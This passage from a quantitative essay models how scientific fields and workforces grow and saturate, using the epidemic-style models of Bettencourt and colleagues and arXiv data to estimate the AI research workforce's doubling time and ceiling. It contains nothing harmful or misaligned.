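| 0.56% (Japan, 2022) | 2066 | 2071 |
| 1% | 2084 | 2092 |
| 100% | 2230 | 2258 |

Price estimated that the United States would reach the final row, with its whole population working in science, between 2029 and 2063. For the world, at the present growth rate instead of his, the date is about two centuries later. If the UN's average leaves out countries with few researchers, each date in the table should be a few years later still.

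If 1% of a world population of ten billion were researchers, there would be 100 million of them, compared with 10 or 11 million now. Fewer than half of all people have jobs, so researchers would make up more than 2% of workers, a higher share than South Korea's 1.67%. DevelopmentAid reports that the share of researchers in the average OECD country, apparently as a share of employment, rose from 0.8% to 1.1% between 2015 and 2024. At that rate the share doubles in about twenty years, though rounding makes this estimate uncertain.

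Recruits would not obviously run out. If research careers last 40 years and people live for 75, about 1.9% of each generation would have to become researchers to keep them at 1% of the population, and far more than that already go to university.

Money could be a tighter limit. Istanbul Medipol University reports that world R&D spending rose from 1.72% of GDP in 2015 to 1.93% in 2021. At that rate, the share would double in about 36 years. If both this share and the share of people doing research followed their trends until 1% of people did research, R&D would take 6.5 to 7.6% of world GDP, compared with 5.1% in South Korea today. The world would pass South Korea's current share around 2072, when about 0.6 to 0.7% of people would be doing research.

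## How single fields grow and level off

The number of researchers worldwide doubles about every 20 to 25 years. A single field can double in two years, and it can stop growing while science as a whole keeps growing. A young field grows this fast because scientists move into it from other fields, so its growth doesn't have to wait for universities to train new ones.

Suppose a country has 100,000 scientists, and their number grows by 3% a year. One hundred of them start a new field that 5,000 people, including the founders, have the skills and willingness to work in. At first each member draws in one new colleague every two years, and this rate falls in proportion to the number of people left to recruit.

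| Year | New field | All scientists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 700 | 115,900 |
| 10 | 3,100 | 134,400 |
| 15 | 4,900 | 155,800 |

The field grows by 47% a year for the first five years. By year 15 it is growing by less than 3% a year, more slowly than science as a whole, because the scientists who could easily move into it have already done so. Its rapid growth does not increase the country's total number of scientists, since the recruits were already scientists.

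A field's size also limits how much it can grow. In a country with 100,000 scientists, a field of 100 can grow fiftyfold by attracting 5% of them, but a field of 20,000 could grow only fivefold even if it drew in all the rest.

### Physicists who change field

*Taking Census of Physics* (Battiston, Musciotto et al., 2019) measured this kind of movement among 135,877 physicists who published at least five classifiable papers between 1985 and 2015. It assigned each of them to the subfields where they published more than the average physicist. About 19,000 worked in astrophysics, but only 3% of the full sample (about 4,100) had published their first paper there. Even if all 4,100 stayed, nearly four in five astrophysicists had started elsewhere. For interdisciplinary physics, which applies physics to other sciences, the share was more than four in five.

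Most of these people kept working in their old subject. Sixty-three percent of the physicists were active in two or more subfields, so adding up the subfields' sizes would count many people more than once.

Astrophysics and interdisciplinary physics each drew a few per cent of entrants in 1985, but after 2010 they drew more than 27% and 20% respectively. Condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids, had the largest share in 1985 but less than 5% after 2010. Yet physics as a whole grew steadily. *Trends in condensed matter physics* (2012) reports that the yearly number of physics papers doubled about every 16 years from 1950 to 2011.

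Newcomers usually enter a field through someone they know. On average, 82% of physicists wrote their first paper in a subfield with a co-author who had already published in it. Because of this personal contact, some researchers model the growth of a field with the mathematics of epidemics.

### The epidemic model

Goffman and Newill first applied epidemic theory to the spread of ideas in 1964. In their model, which *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012) reviews, scientists who write on a topic are the infected, and others catch it from them. Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, added a training stage and fitted the result to six fields. They divide people into four groups:

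- S, people who could take up the topic but have not
- E, newcomers in training
- I, active authors
- R, people who have stopped publishing on it

N is the sum of the four groups. The groups change according to these equations:

dS/dt = ΛN − βSI/N

dE/dt = βSI/N − κE − ρEI/N

dI/dt = κE + ρEI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

The pool of potential recruits grows at rate Λ, or in some fields by a fixed number of people a year. Active authors recruit from this pool at rate β, and recruitment slows as the pool empties. Newcomers train for 1/κ years on average, and authors stay active for 1/γ years. Newcomers train faster when they meet many active authors, an effect represented by ρ, but this mattered little except in research on prions, the misfolded proteins that cause "mad cow disease".

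An active author who recruits β people a year for 1/γ years recruits β/γ people in total. In carbon nanotube research, the fitted values are about one recruit a year for ten years, or about ten recruits per author.

The speed of early growth follows from the equations. While nearly everyone is still in the pool, S/N is close to 1. If newcomers and active authors both grow at a rate λ, and the ρ term is left out, the middle two equations become λE = βI − κE and λI = κE − γI. Combining them gives

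(λ + κ)(λ + γ) = βκ

Solving this for λ with the published values gives the early doubling times below. They come from the fitted model, not from direct counts of people.

| Field | Potential recruits at the start | Years in training | Years active | Early doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum computing | 11,627 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 1.4 years |
| Carbon nanotubes | 30,464 | 2.0 | 10 | 1.6 years |
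| H5N1 influenza ("bird flu") | 9,057 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 years |
| Prions and scrapie | 14,262 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 7 years |
| Cosmological inflation | 930 | 5.0 | 4.8 | limited by recruits |
| Cosmic strings | 14 | 4.0 | 0.6 | limited by recruits |

The last two fields are rival theories about the early universe, and both drew on a small community of theoretical physicists. In the fitted model, cosmological inflation used up its 930 potential recruits almost at once, then could grow only as fast as new potential recruits appeared, about 7% a year. The total number of people who had ever published on it rose in nearly a straight line for more than twenty years.

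### What ended the growth

Bettencourt and colleagues counted authors by searching large databases for keywords. For cosmological inflation they used citations to twelve key articles instead, because a keyword search would also have returned economics papers.

Growth slowed in two of the six fields, cosmic strings and prions. Fewer newcomers chose cosmic strings after new measurements of distant supernovae and the radiation left over from the Big Bang favoured inflation, though hundreds of new authors still joined the field each year. Prion research grew after the scare over mad cow disease and slowed when funding ran short in the late 1990s.

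The model predicted that research on carbon nanotubes would saturate within about a decade, and that quantum computing would show some saturation within five to ten years, or by about 2018. The quantum computing forecast has probably failed. In 2018 the United States and the European Union both launched large quantum research programmes, and a model fitted to earlier recruitment cannot predict such decisions.

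All six curves show the running total of authors. When such a total flattens, newcomers have stopped arriving, and by then the number of active authors may already be shrinking. In the prion model, if recruitment stopped completely, half of the active authors would be gone within two years. With the fitted 469 potential recruits a year, the field would instead settle at

469 × 2.7 ≈ 1,270 active authors

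while the running total went on rising by 469 a year.

The good fits are also weaker evidence for contagion than they look. The model has up to nine adjustable numbers, counting the starting sizes of the groups, and the curves it fits are smooth. Some fitted values are hard to believe, such as an active period of seven months for authors writing on cosmic strings. In an earlier version of the study, *Population Modeling of the Emergence and Development of Scientific Fields* (Bettencourt, Castillo-Chávez and colleagues, 2006), doubling the contact rate barely changed the curve for cosmological inflation. The data for that field show a steady supply of physicists but reveal little about how the idea spread among them.

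### Papers and people in a growing field

Bettencourt and colleagues also found that the number of new papers in a year is proportional to the number of new authors raised to a power α, which was 1.32 for carbon nanotubes and 0.78 for prions. When the yearly number of new authors doubles, the number of new papers therefore grows by a factor of 2.5 in nanotube research but only 1.7 in prion research. Paper counts would overstate the growth in new authors for nanotubes and understate it for prions.

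They read an α below 1 as a typical sign of a dying subject, because each paper takes more people. Their own data don't support this very well, since H5N1 influenza had an α of 0.87 but was a young, fast-growing field with no sign of saturation. Large medical teams could also produce an α that low.

### Crane's invisible colleges

The idea that fields grow through contact between scientists was already central to *Invisible Colleges* (1972), by the sociologist Diana Crane. Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary* reports that she studied 102 authors in mathematics and 221 in rural sociology. The mathematicians worked on finite groups and the sociologists on the spread of innovations.

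Crane argued that a research area grows along a logistic curve because ideas spread socially, and she matched parts of the curve to stages in the life of a research community. Researchers are scattered at first, then form circles of collaborators during fast growth. Specialisation and controversy appear as growth slows, and finally membership shrinks.

Her earlier work suggests that many of a field's new ideas appear before most of its researchers join. Crane-Hervé and Lécuyer (1969), in *La diffusion des innovations scientifiques*, analysed all the publications over twenty-five years in one problem area of sociology. About a third of the innovations date from the period when only 5% of the area's eventual authors had published. There were more than nine times as many innovations per new author in that period as later. This is one small area, though, and it may be easier for something to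 count as new when little has been written.

*Beyond Invisible Colleges* (Chubin, 1985) describes two objections to Crane's curves. The sociologist Warren Hagstrom thought that straight lines or exponential curves fitted most of her graphs equally well. That is not surprising with samples of one or two hundred authors, which may include only a handful of newcomers a year. Gilbert and Woolgar objected that a specialty has no natural boundary, so the shape of its curve depends on which papers the analyst includes.

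In the 2008 study, carbon nanotubes had more authors than any of the other five fields. *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015) lists only 4,190 nanotube authors up to 2011, less than a third of its figure for prions. Either the later search defined the field much more narrowly or one of the counts is wrong.

### Why newcomers prefer fast fields

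The marine geologist H. W. Menard's *Science: Growth and Change* (1971) has one chapter on the growth of the sciences and another called *Papers and Citations and Scientific Fame*. A field's growth can affect its members' reputations because it determines how quickly they become senior relative to others. In a field that has doubled every five years, someone who joined ten years ago arrived before 75% of everyone who has ever entered it. If the field doubles only every 35 years, the figure is 18%.

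Ambitious young scientists have good reason to choose a fast-growing field, and their arrival makes it grow faster still. The advantage disappears when growth slows, so the slowdown itself puts off new recruits. The number of newcomers may then fall more abruptly than it would if the field were only running out of potential recruits.

### Rise and fall among 72 fields

*Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (Singh, Barme and colleagues, 2021) compared many more fields, using the subject labels that authors attached to 1.46 million arXiv papers up to 2018. For 66 of the 72 fields analysed, the field's share of each year's papers rose quickly to a peak and then fell more slowly, along a curve with only two adjustable numbers, the peak year p and a width w.

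A falling share does not have to mean a shrinking field, because the whole archive was doubling every six years, or growing at a continuous rate of about 0.116 a year. On the fitted curve, the share changes at the rate

(e^(−(t − p)/w) − 1) / w

which is zero at the peak and approaches −1/w long afterwards. The number of papers in the field grows as long as this rate plus 0.116 is positive. If w is four years, the number of papers peaks about two and a half years after the share does, and if w is six years, about seven years after. When w is more than 8.7 years, the share falls for ever but the number of papers never does, provided the archive keeps its pace.

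The 72 fields also don't show how often fields decline. Singh and colleagues started with 175 and kept only those with a single peak at least three years before the end of the data, which excluded any field that was still rising or had declined and recovered. A field's share can also fall for reasons unrelated to its health. High-energy physicists adopted arXiv early, so their share was bound to drop as other disciplines joined.

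The study supports the idea that young fields depend on researchers from other fields. Authors who published in a field's earliest stage used 16.9 subject labels on average over their careers, compared with 7.9 for those who published in its latest stage. Part of the gap exists because the early authors also wrote twice as many papers.

### Speed, duration and decline

Bettencourt and Kaiser's author totals allow a rough estimate of how fast successful fields grow. Each field's starting number of authors is uncertain, so the last two columns give its average doubling time if it began with 10 or 100.

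| Field | Period | Authors | Doubling time from 10 | Doubling time from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 1990–2010 | 333,990 | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |
| H5N1 influenza | 1988–2011 | 66,629 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1992–2011 | 4,190 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| String theory | 1974–2005 | 25,022 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Cosmological inflation | 1981–2005 | 3,410 | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| Sustainability science | 1974–2009 | 36,984 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
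| Cosmic strings | 1976–2005 | 2,292 | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| Quantum computing | 1967–2005 | 7,518 | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| Prions and scrapie | 1960–2005 | 14,620 | 4.3 | 6.3 |

All nine fields grew several times faster than the world's research workforce does now. These growth rates are averages over the whole period, including any slow years. Quantum computing, for example, grew very slowly for two decades before it began growing quickly in the mid-1990s.

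In the two fields where growth slowed, the fast phase had lasted about fifteen to twenty years. Several other fields were still growing fast when the data ended, so the fast phase may typically last longer. Slower growth can last much longer. For example, the literature on determinants that Price studied grew exponentially for more than a century.

There is no good estimate of how often the number of people in a field falls after it levels off. Running totals can't fall, and Singh and colleagues selected fields whose share had already dropped, so their sample can't show how common declines are. The number of American physics doctorates fell by nearly half in the 1970s, but that figure counts entrants to a whole discipline, not the people working in a single field.

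The choice of cases makes early growth look faster than it usually is. Bettencourt and colleagues studied fields that had followed a discovery, a breakthrough or a surge of interest, which excludes topics that attracted twenty people and then faded. Their table of nine fields omits cold fusion, a 1989 claim that other laboratories could not confirm. Cold fusion does appear in earlier network research by Bettencourt and Kaiser, where it was the only field whose authors did not become more closely linked as their number grew.

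The bias can be large. Suppose 100 topics begin with ten authors each, and fifteen years later five have 5,000 authors while the other 95 still have ten. The number of authors on each of the five successful topics doubled every 1.7 years, but the total across all 100 topics doubled only every 3.2 years, and the typical topic did not grow.

The early failures matter less for a field that has already reached several thousand people, since it has passed the point where most topics fade. The timing of the studies matters more, because researchers tend to examine a field while it is in fashion. Bettencourt and colleagues collected their data on nanotubes, influenza and quantum computing during the boom, before any slowdown could appear.

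## How fast the AI research workforce has grown

Published counts of people in AI research have doubling times ranging from ten months to eleven years. The fastest-growing counts cover a single company or conference, and the slowest covers all of computer science. Corrected as far as the data allow, the counts suggest that the number of people publishing AI research has doubled every four and a half to seven and a half years since the early 2010s. That is faster than Price's doubling time of ten to fifteen years for science as a whole, but much slower than most of the raw counts.

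### The available counts

Most counts of AI researchers rely on names from papers and conferences, because no one takes a census of the field and the employer surveys used for national totals seldom separate AI from the rest of computing.

AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* reports on an analysis by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, a think tank. They found that the number of different authors with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading conference on machine learning (programs that learn from data), rose from 9,617 in 2022 to 25,677 in 2025. Attendance at NeurIPS grew from 1,354 in 2010 (NeurIPS, 2025) to about 26,380 in 2025 (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*, 2026). At ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, Li and colleagues found that the number of people submitting papers grew 25-fold between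 2017 and 2025.

The conference run by AAAI, a learned society for AI, had more submitting authors than either. *Vol. 40 No. 47* of AAAI's 2026 proceedings reports more than 75,000, while the AAAI blog gives around 70,000. Neither source gives an earlier count, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

arXiv is again the best source for counting people who write AI papers. Li and colleagues grouped eight of its computer science categories, including machine learning, language, vision and robotics, as "Broad AI". About 570,000 people wrote or co-wrote at least one preprint in these categories between 2010 and 2025. Based on the published growth rates, the yearly number of authors rose about 46-fold between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025.

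Stanford HAI also uses data from a company called Zeki, which identifies AI authors and inventors from papers, datasets and models. It found 220,520 of them in the United States in 2025, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. The 21 countries listed have about 523,000 in total, but China is not included. Coverage elsewhere looks uneven too, since South Korea has the most AI patents per head but only 5,960 people on the list, fewer than Singapore. The American figure equals 15% of the full-time-equivalent researchers that the OECD counted there in 2020, so the list probably includes many people who do AI research only occasionally. Without earlier totals, the list can't be used to measure growth.

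There is no good public count of research and engineering staff at the leading AI developers. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, a forum post that combines media reports with estimates by market research firms, counts all employees. It puts OpenAI at about 7,400 people in 2025, growing 2.0-fold a year, and Anthropic at about 2,300, growing 2.4-fold. Google DeepMind still had many more staff than either, according to Epoch AI (2025), a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

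There is also no good count of people with AI research job titles. Job advertisements are the nearest substitute, but they measure the posts a company wants to fill rather than its current staff. Epoch AI warns that one advertisement for a research engineer may lead to one hire, ten or none.

Doctorates give a rough idea of recruitment. Stark Insider (2026), a news site citing the Stanford index, reports that the yearly number of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada rose 22% between 2022 and 2024.

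Every doubling time in the table is calculated from the start and end values alone. Where only the growth is known, the start value is set to 1. For periods given as 2011–2024, the start and end values are the averages for 2010–2012 and 2023–2025. The 2024 staff numbers are calculated back from the growth rates.

| Count | Period | Start | End | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all staff | 2024–2025 | about 960 | about 2,300 | 0.8 years | *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* |
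| OpenAI, all staff | 2024–2025 | about 3,700 | about 7,400 | 1.0 years | *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* |
| Authors submitting to ICLR | 2017–2025 | 1 | 25 | 1.7 years | Li and colleagues |
| Authors of accepted NeurIPS papers | 2022–2025 | 9,617 | 25,677 | 2.1 years | Hindustan Times |
| Authors of AI preprints on arXiv | 2011–2024 | 1 | 46.5 | 2.3 years | Li and colleagues |
| NeurIPS attendance | 2010–2025 | 1,354 | 26,380 | 3.5 years | NeurIPS, Stanford HAI |
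| Authors of all computer science preprints on arXiv | 2021–2025 | 156,000 | 309,000 | 4.1 years | Li and colleagues |
| New AI doctorates, US and Canada (a flow) | 2022–2024 | 1 | 1.22 | 7.0 years | Stark Insider |
| Authors of formally published computer science | 2011–2024 | 1 | 2.26 | 11 years | Li and colleagues |

### Growth at one conference or company

A conference can grow because the field grows or because researchers start sending it papers they would have sent elsewhere. The number of ICLR authors doubled every 1.7 years, faster than the number of AI preprint authors, so ICLR was probably gaining share. Submissions to NeurIPS and ICLR have also grown at very different rates. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) gives 9,467 NeurIPS submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, a doubling every 4.2 years. According to root's forum post *Record-Breaking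 Submissions*, ICLR submissions rose from 4,955 in 2023 to 19,797 in 2026, a doubling every 1.5 years. The periods differ, but the two conferences draw on the same researchers, so their growth rates should be closer if both only tracked the size of the field.

The count of accepted authors also depends on how many papers a conference accepts. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of its 21,575 submissions in 2025. If it had accepted twice as many, the number of authors would have risen steeply without anyone joining the field.

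A single conference can also be unrepresentative. Around 20,000 of AAAI's nearly 29,000 submissions came from China, more than two-thirds. China accounted for only 17.8% of the AI publications that Stanford HAI counted in 2024, although the country was unknown for 39% of them. Adding conferences together doesn't solve this, because someone who attends three of them is counted three times. The 16 conferences that Stanford HAI follows drew about 101,000 attendances in 2025, including online ones.

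Company headcounts overstate the growth of research for a different reason, which is that they also count people who don't do research. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs were the largest hiring category at both OpenAI and Anthropic. If a company's headcount doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 in a year while its research staff grows from 500 to 800, the research staff would take about a year and a half to double at that pace.

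The growth rates are also rough. Some of the estimates behind *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* are dated only by year, and the choice of date within that year can change the calculated growth rate by 0.4-fold a year. OpenAI's staff could therefore have been growing 1.6-fold a year, doubling every 18 months.

These companies are also small compared with the field. At the table's rates, OpenAI and Anthropic together added about 5,000 people in the year to 2025. Over the same period, the number of people posting computer science preprints grew by roughly 49,000, if it kept to its average rate. Even if every new employee had been a researcher, they would equal only about a tenth of that growth. An experienced researcher who moves from a university to OpenAI also doesn't increase the number of researchers in the field.

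But author counts miss many people who do work in AI research. According to Stanford HAI, industry produced 92% of the notable AI models of 2025 but only 11.5% of the AI publications of 2024 with a known affiliation. If developers hire fast and publish little, author counts understate the workforce's growth. Nobody has published the research staff numbers needed to calculate by how much.

### The move to arXiv

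Counts of arXiv authors grow partly because posting there has become more common. Li and colleagues found that the number of computer science papers on arXiv grew 12.3-fold between 2010 and 2023, while the number of formally published papers in DBLP, a bibliography of computer science journals and conferences, only doubled. They also found that the share of DBLP authors with a preprint on arXiv rose by 25 percentage points over those years.

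Their data allow a rough correction. Li and colleagues give growth in log points, which are hundredths of a natural logarithm and can be added together. Authors in DBLP grew by 6.27 log points a year between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025. On arXiv, AI authors outgrew computer science authors as a whole by 9.06 points a year. If they had the same lead in journals and conferences, the number of AI authors there grew by

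6.27 + 9.06 = 15.33 log points a year, a doubling every 4.5 years

This is nearly twice the doubling time on arXiv. It is probably still too short, because AI researchers may well have taken up arXiv more eagerly than other computer scientists, which would exaggerate their relative growth.

Publication counts give a second estimate that depends much less on arXiv. Stanford HAI counted about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, with preprint servers supplying only a quarter of the 2024 total. That is a doubling every 8.2 years, or 8.4 log points a year. The number of authors has grown somewhat faster, because output per author, with credit divided among co-authors, fell by about 0.8 log points a year for AI preprints and 1.4 for formally published computer science. Adding either rate to the growth in papers gives a doubling time of seven to seven and a half years for AI authors.

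### Newcomers and relabelled researchers

These counts don't distinguish statisticians who take up neural networks from those who continue their existing work and start calling it machine learning. Both raise the number of AI authors, but only the first group has joined AI research. Stanford HAI's classifier identifies AI papers by their titles and abstracts, so a change of vocabulary may be enough to move a paper into AI, which already makes up 41% of computer science publications.

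The earlier publications of people posting on arXiv give some idea of how many are new to the field. Between 2010 and 2024, the yearly number of people posting their first computer science preprint grew 6.9-fold among those who had already published in computer science, 19.9-fold among those who had published only in other subjects, and 20.9-fold among those with no earlier publications on record. Existing computer scientists were still the largest group, but their slower growth means that relabelling within computer science cannot explain most of the acceleration on arXiv. These figures cover all of computer science, not just AI.

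The count also includes people from other subjects. Of the 26,104 entrants in 2024 who had published only outside computer science, 40% came mainly from the life sciences and medicine and 35% from engineering. A radiologist who supplies images for one paper on automated diagnosis counts as much as someone who trains neural networks all year.

The number of computer science authors in DBLP doubled every 11 years, which is within Price's range. AI grew faster, so some of its growth must have come at the expense of other parts of computer science, much as astrophysics grew by attracting physicists from elsewhere. Li and colleagues do not track individual authors between subfields, so we don't know how large this shift was.

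### Larger teams and help from AI

Longer author lists bring in people who contribute little. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) uses a collection of nearly 500,000 AI papers, in which the average number of authors per paper doubled from 2.1 in 1990 to 4.2 in 2021. The share of papers with a single author fell from 31% to 3%.

Counting only first authors removes this effect, since each paper has just one. Among AI preprints, the number of first authors doubled every 2.5 years, compared with 2.3 years for all authors, so larger teams explain little of the growth on arXiv. They explain more of the growth in formally published computer science, where the number of first authors doubled every 13 years between 2010–2012 and 2021–2023, and the number of all authors every 10.4 years.

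Some of the recent growth in arXiv authors comes from marginal contributors. Li and colleagues divided credit for each paper equally among its authors and identified computer science authors whose credit for the year totaled less than a quarter of one paper. In 2025, 90% of them had signed only one paper, which had at least five authors. Their share of all authors rose by about 7.5 percentage points between 2021 and 2025. Excluding them lengthens the doubling time for computer science authors on arXiv from about four years to about five.

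From 2022 to 2025, growth in the number of authors still accounted for 98.9% of the growth in computer science papers on arXiv, or 91.1% when counting only first authors. AI writing tools therefore had only a small direct effect on each researcher's productivity after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The tools may also have helped people publish who would otherwise have written nothing, and these people would be counted as new authors.

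AI might also replace co-authors, which would make author counts understate the workforce's growth. *Return of the solo author* (2026) finds that the long rise in authors per paper flattened or reversed in most fields after November 2022. The evidence is weaker for preprints, where several fields show essentially no change, and the analysis leaves out 2025 because databases were still incomplete for that year.

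### The range that remains

The corrected doubling times are 4.5 years from arXiv and DBLP and about 7.5 years from Stanford HAI's publications, or growth of 17% and 10% a year. Price's doubling times for science were ten to fifteen years, or growth of 7% to 5% a year. The number of people publishing AI research has therefore doubled 1.3 to 3.3 times as fast as science did in Price's estimates. The slower AI estimate deserves somewhat more weight because it doesn't assume that AI's lead on arXiv holds in journals. But either estimate could be too fast if much of the growth comes from research being relabeled as AI.

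The range describes an average since the early 2010s. The latest figures conflict on whether growth has sped up. Stanford HAI found only 6.3% more AI publications in 2024 than in 2023, which would mean a doubling every eleven years, while ICLR submissions rose by 70% between the 2025 and 2026 conferences. The first figure may be too low because databases take time to record recent papers, and the second may overstate growth if ICLR is still drawing papers away from other conferences.

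The range is also for headcounts. No public count shows whether the number of full-time-equivalent AI researchers grew more slowly or faster. It could have grown more slowly if most of the new authors work on AI for a few weeks a year, or faster if companies' research staff who don't publish have multiplied as quickly as the companies' payrolls.

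## What the record implies for the AI research workforce

The number of people publishing AI research has doubled every 4.5 to 7.5 years since the early 2010s. Most of the workforces described so far also grew by a steady percentage for a time, then slowed. How useful their history is for predicting AI's growth depends on how similar the cases are and how far AI is from whatever will limit it.

The table lists the cases whose data include a period of fast growth. All the counts are of people, but the physics figures are for new doctorates each year, while the figures for the two small fields include everyone who had ever published on the subject.

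| Case | Fast growth | Doubling time | What ended it | Growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists worldwide | 1660s to about 1960 | 10–15 years | leading countries slowed | doubling every 20–25 years |
| American researchers | until the 1960s | about 10 years | probably federal budget cuts | doubling every 26 years since 1981 |
| American physics doctorates | 1900–1970 | 10.5 years | government money and jobs | fell 47% in nine years; by 2025, 27% above the 1971 peak |
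| British researchers | 1994–2006 | 13 years | unclear | doubling every 50 years |
| Chinese R&D personnel | 2003–2023 | 7 years | unclear | about 5% a year |
| Prion research | 15–20 years | 4–6 years | funding | no count of active authors |
| Cosmic strings | 15–20 years | 4–6 years | evidence for a rival theory | hundreds of newcomers a year |
| AI authors | since the early 2010s | 4.5–7.5 years | still growing | |

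Japan and Russia are missing because their fast growth predates the available counts. Japan's research workforce has since stagnated, and Russia's has shrunk by more than a third.

Where the cause of a slowdown is known, it was usually a lack of money or jobs. No country in the table ran out of people able to do research. Growth usually continued at a lower rate, even in American physics, which had the sharpest break. Hecht reports that the number of entries in *Physics Abstracts* grew by 12% a year from 1945 to 1971 and by 3% a year from then until 1999, while the number of new doctorates fell by almost half and then recovered.

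The physics profession had expected a shortage of physicists and did not foresee the job crisis. Koch (1971), in *On physics and employment of physicists in 1970*, reviewed the first forty years of the American Institute of Physics and asked why it had come about "so abruptly".

Applying these cases to AI requires accepting three claims: that AI researchers multiply as earlier scientists did, that a ceiling limits their number, and that growth will therefore slow within some number of years. The ceiling is the safest of these claims, and the timing is the weakest.

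### How AI researchers multiply

Price thought that science grew in proportion to its size because scientists train more scientists. Training has a maximum speed. Suppose that all 15 of the doctoral students whom Goodstein, in *After the Big Crunch*, attributes to the average research professor become professors themselves, twenty years after their teacher. The profession then grows 15-fold in twenty years, which is a doubling every

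20 / log₂ 15 ≈ 5.1 years

Real professions grow far more slowly by this route, because most graduates do something else. AI research has grown at close to the maximum rate, so it must have recruited many people whom its own professors did not train. Data on its authors' education support this inference. According to Stanford HAI, 42% of American AI authors and inventors had a doctorate in 2025, and 34% had stopped at a master's degree. In India, 19% had a doctorate and a third had only a bachelor's degree.

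AI therefore recruits much as astrophysics did, by drawing in people trained in other fields. This makes a sudden slowdown easier, because those people can move back. A profession that trains its own recruits keeps growing for years after its intake stops rising.

However, AI is no longer the size of a young field. It has had 570,000 preprint authors since 2010, more than the 334,000 that Bettencourt and Kaiser counted over twenty years in nanotechnology, the largest of the nine young fields they studied.

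### The ceiling

Price argued that the number of scientists cannot grow faster than the population forever, and the same is true of AI researchers relative to all researchers. The best available headcount, from the company Zeki, is about 523,000 AI authors and inventors in 21 countries. Leaving out China makes this count too low, but including people who do AI research only occasionally makes it too high, so 500,000 is a reasonable round number. The world has about ten million full-time-equivalent researchers, which makes AI's share roughly 5%.

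The world's total number of researchers doubles about every 22 years. If the number of AI researchers doubles every 4.5 years, their share of the total doubles every 5.7 years, because 1/4.5 − 1/22 = 1/5.7. If it doubles every 7.5 years, their share doubles every 11.4 years. Growing from 5% to 100% of the total takes 4.3 doublings, or 24 to 49 years. Growth in the number of AI researchers must therefore fall to the general rate by about 2050 on the faster estimate or 2075 on the slower one, unless AI attracts enough people who would never have done research to speed up the growth of the world total.

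The practical ceiling is lower than 100% and depends on who pays. In physics, that was mostly one government. The best-known AI developers pay from revenue and investment, neither of which currently limits their hiring. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at over $40 billion in August 2026, up from $13 billion a year earlier. OpenAI's staff has been growing 1.6- to 2-fold a year, more slowly than its revenue.

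But most AI authors do not work for such companies. Academic institutions produced 68% of the 2024 AI publications that Stanford HAI could assign to a sector. The number of people publishing AI research therefore depends heavily on university posts and public grants, the kind of funding that ran short in physics.

The supply of people could also grow if more women entered the field. Women make up 28% of American AI authors and inventors, and Stanford HAI finds that the gender ratio has stayed flat in almost every country since 2010. If women matched the current number of men, the American total would grow by 45%, or about half a doubling.

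All these limits change. Britain's research workforce nearly doubled after a plateau of more than a decade, and large government programmes begun in 2018 probably overturned a forecast that quantum computing would saturate by about that year. AI research certainly has a ceiling, but nobody can tell from the counts how high it is, and it may change as the field approaches it.

### How many doublings are left

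If the present number of AI researchers is N and the ceiling is K, the number of doublings left is

log₂ (K / N)

Multiplying this by the doubling time gives the year in which unchecked growth would hit the ceiling. On a logistic curve that is also roughly the year in which the workforce passes half its ceiling and its growth rate has fallen by half. With N = 500,000 the results are:

| Ceiling | Doublings left | Years, doubling every 4.5 | Years, doubling every 7.5 | Years, doubling every 15 |
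|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million (a tenth of today's researchers) | 1.0 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 5 million (half of them) | 3.3 | 15 | 25 | 50 |
| 10 million (as many as all of them) | 4.3 | 19 | 32 | 65 |
| 100 million (1% of ten billion people) | 7.6 | 34 | 57 | 115 |

A tenfold error in the estimated ceiling on a workforce's size shifts the predicted date of saturation by log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 doublings. That is 50 years for a workforce that doubles every 15 years, as Price thought science did, but only 10 years for one that doubles every three years, and 15 to 25 years for AI. The date is therefore much less sensitive to the ceiling in a fast-growing field, and a slowdown in AI research can be dated more closely than one in science as a whole.

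This advantage disappears if the ceiling of a young field is harder to guess, as it may well be. At a 15-year doubling time, knowing the ceiling for all science to within a factor of three leaves the saturation date uncertain by 24 years. The uncertainty for AI is 30 to 50 years if its ceiling is known only to within a factor of 100, which is the width of the table's range, from one million to 100 million.

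The slowdown begins to show earlier, at about a tenth of the ceiling, when the growth rate has fallen by a tenth. With a ceiling of ten million, AI research would reach that point after one more doubling, between about 2030 and 2033. With a ceiling of five million, it is at that point now. With a ceiling of one million, it passed that point long ago, and its growth rate should already have halved.

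No one could detect the early stage of saturation in the available counts. If AI's growth rate fell by a tenth, it would go from, say, 12% a year to 10.8%, while estimates of the present rate range from 10% to 17%. An inference from an apparent slowdown would also be fragile. AI publications grew by about 8.8% a year on average from 2013 to 2024, but by only 6.3% in 2024. If the long-run average were the unchecked rate and the 2024 figure were accurate, AI would be at about 27% of its ceiling, and the ceiling would be less than four times the field's present size. But databases add recent papers late, and adding 2.3% more papers to the 2024 count would remove the slowdown.

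### Which past cases resemble AI

The date also depends on which workforce AI research is compared with. A comparison with all science puts the date far off, because growth in the number of scientists worldwide fell by about half over roughly 50 years and then held steady. But countries started and slowed at different times, so the world total smooths out the abrupt changes in each. Interest in AI reached every country within a few years, so AI research has no such spread in timing.

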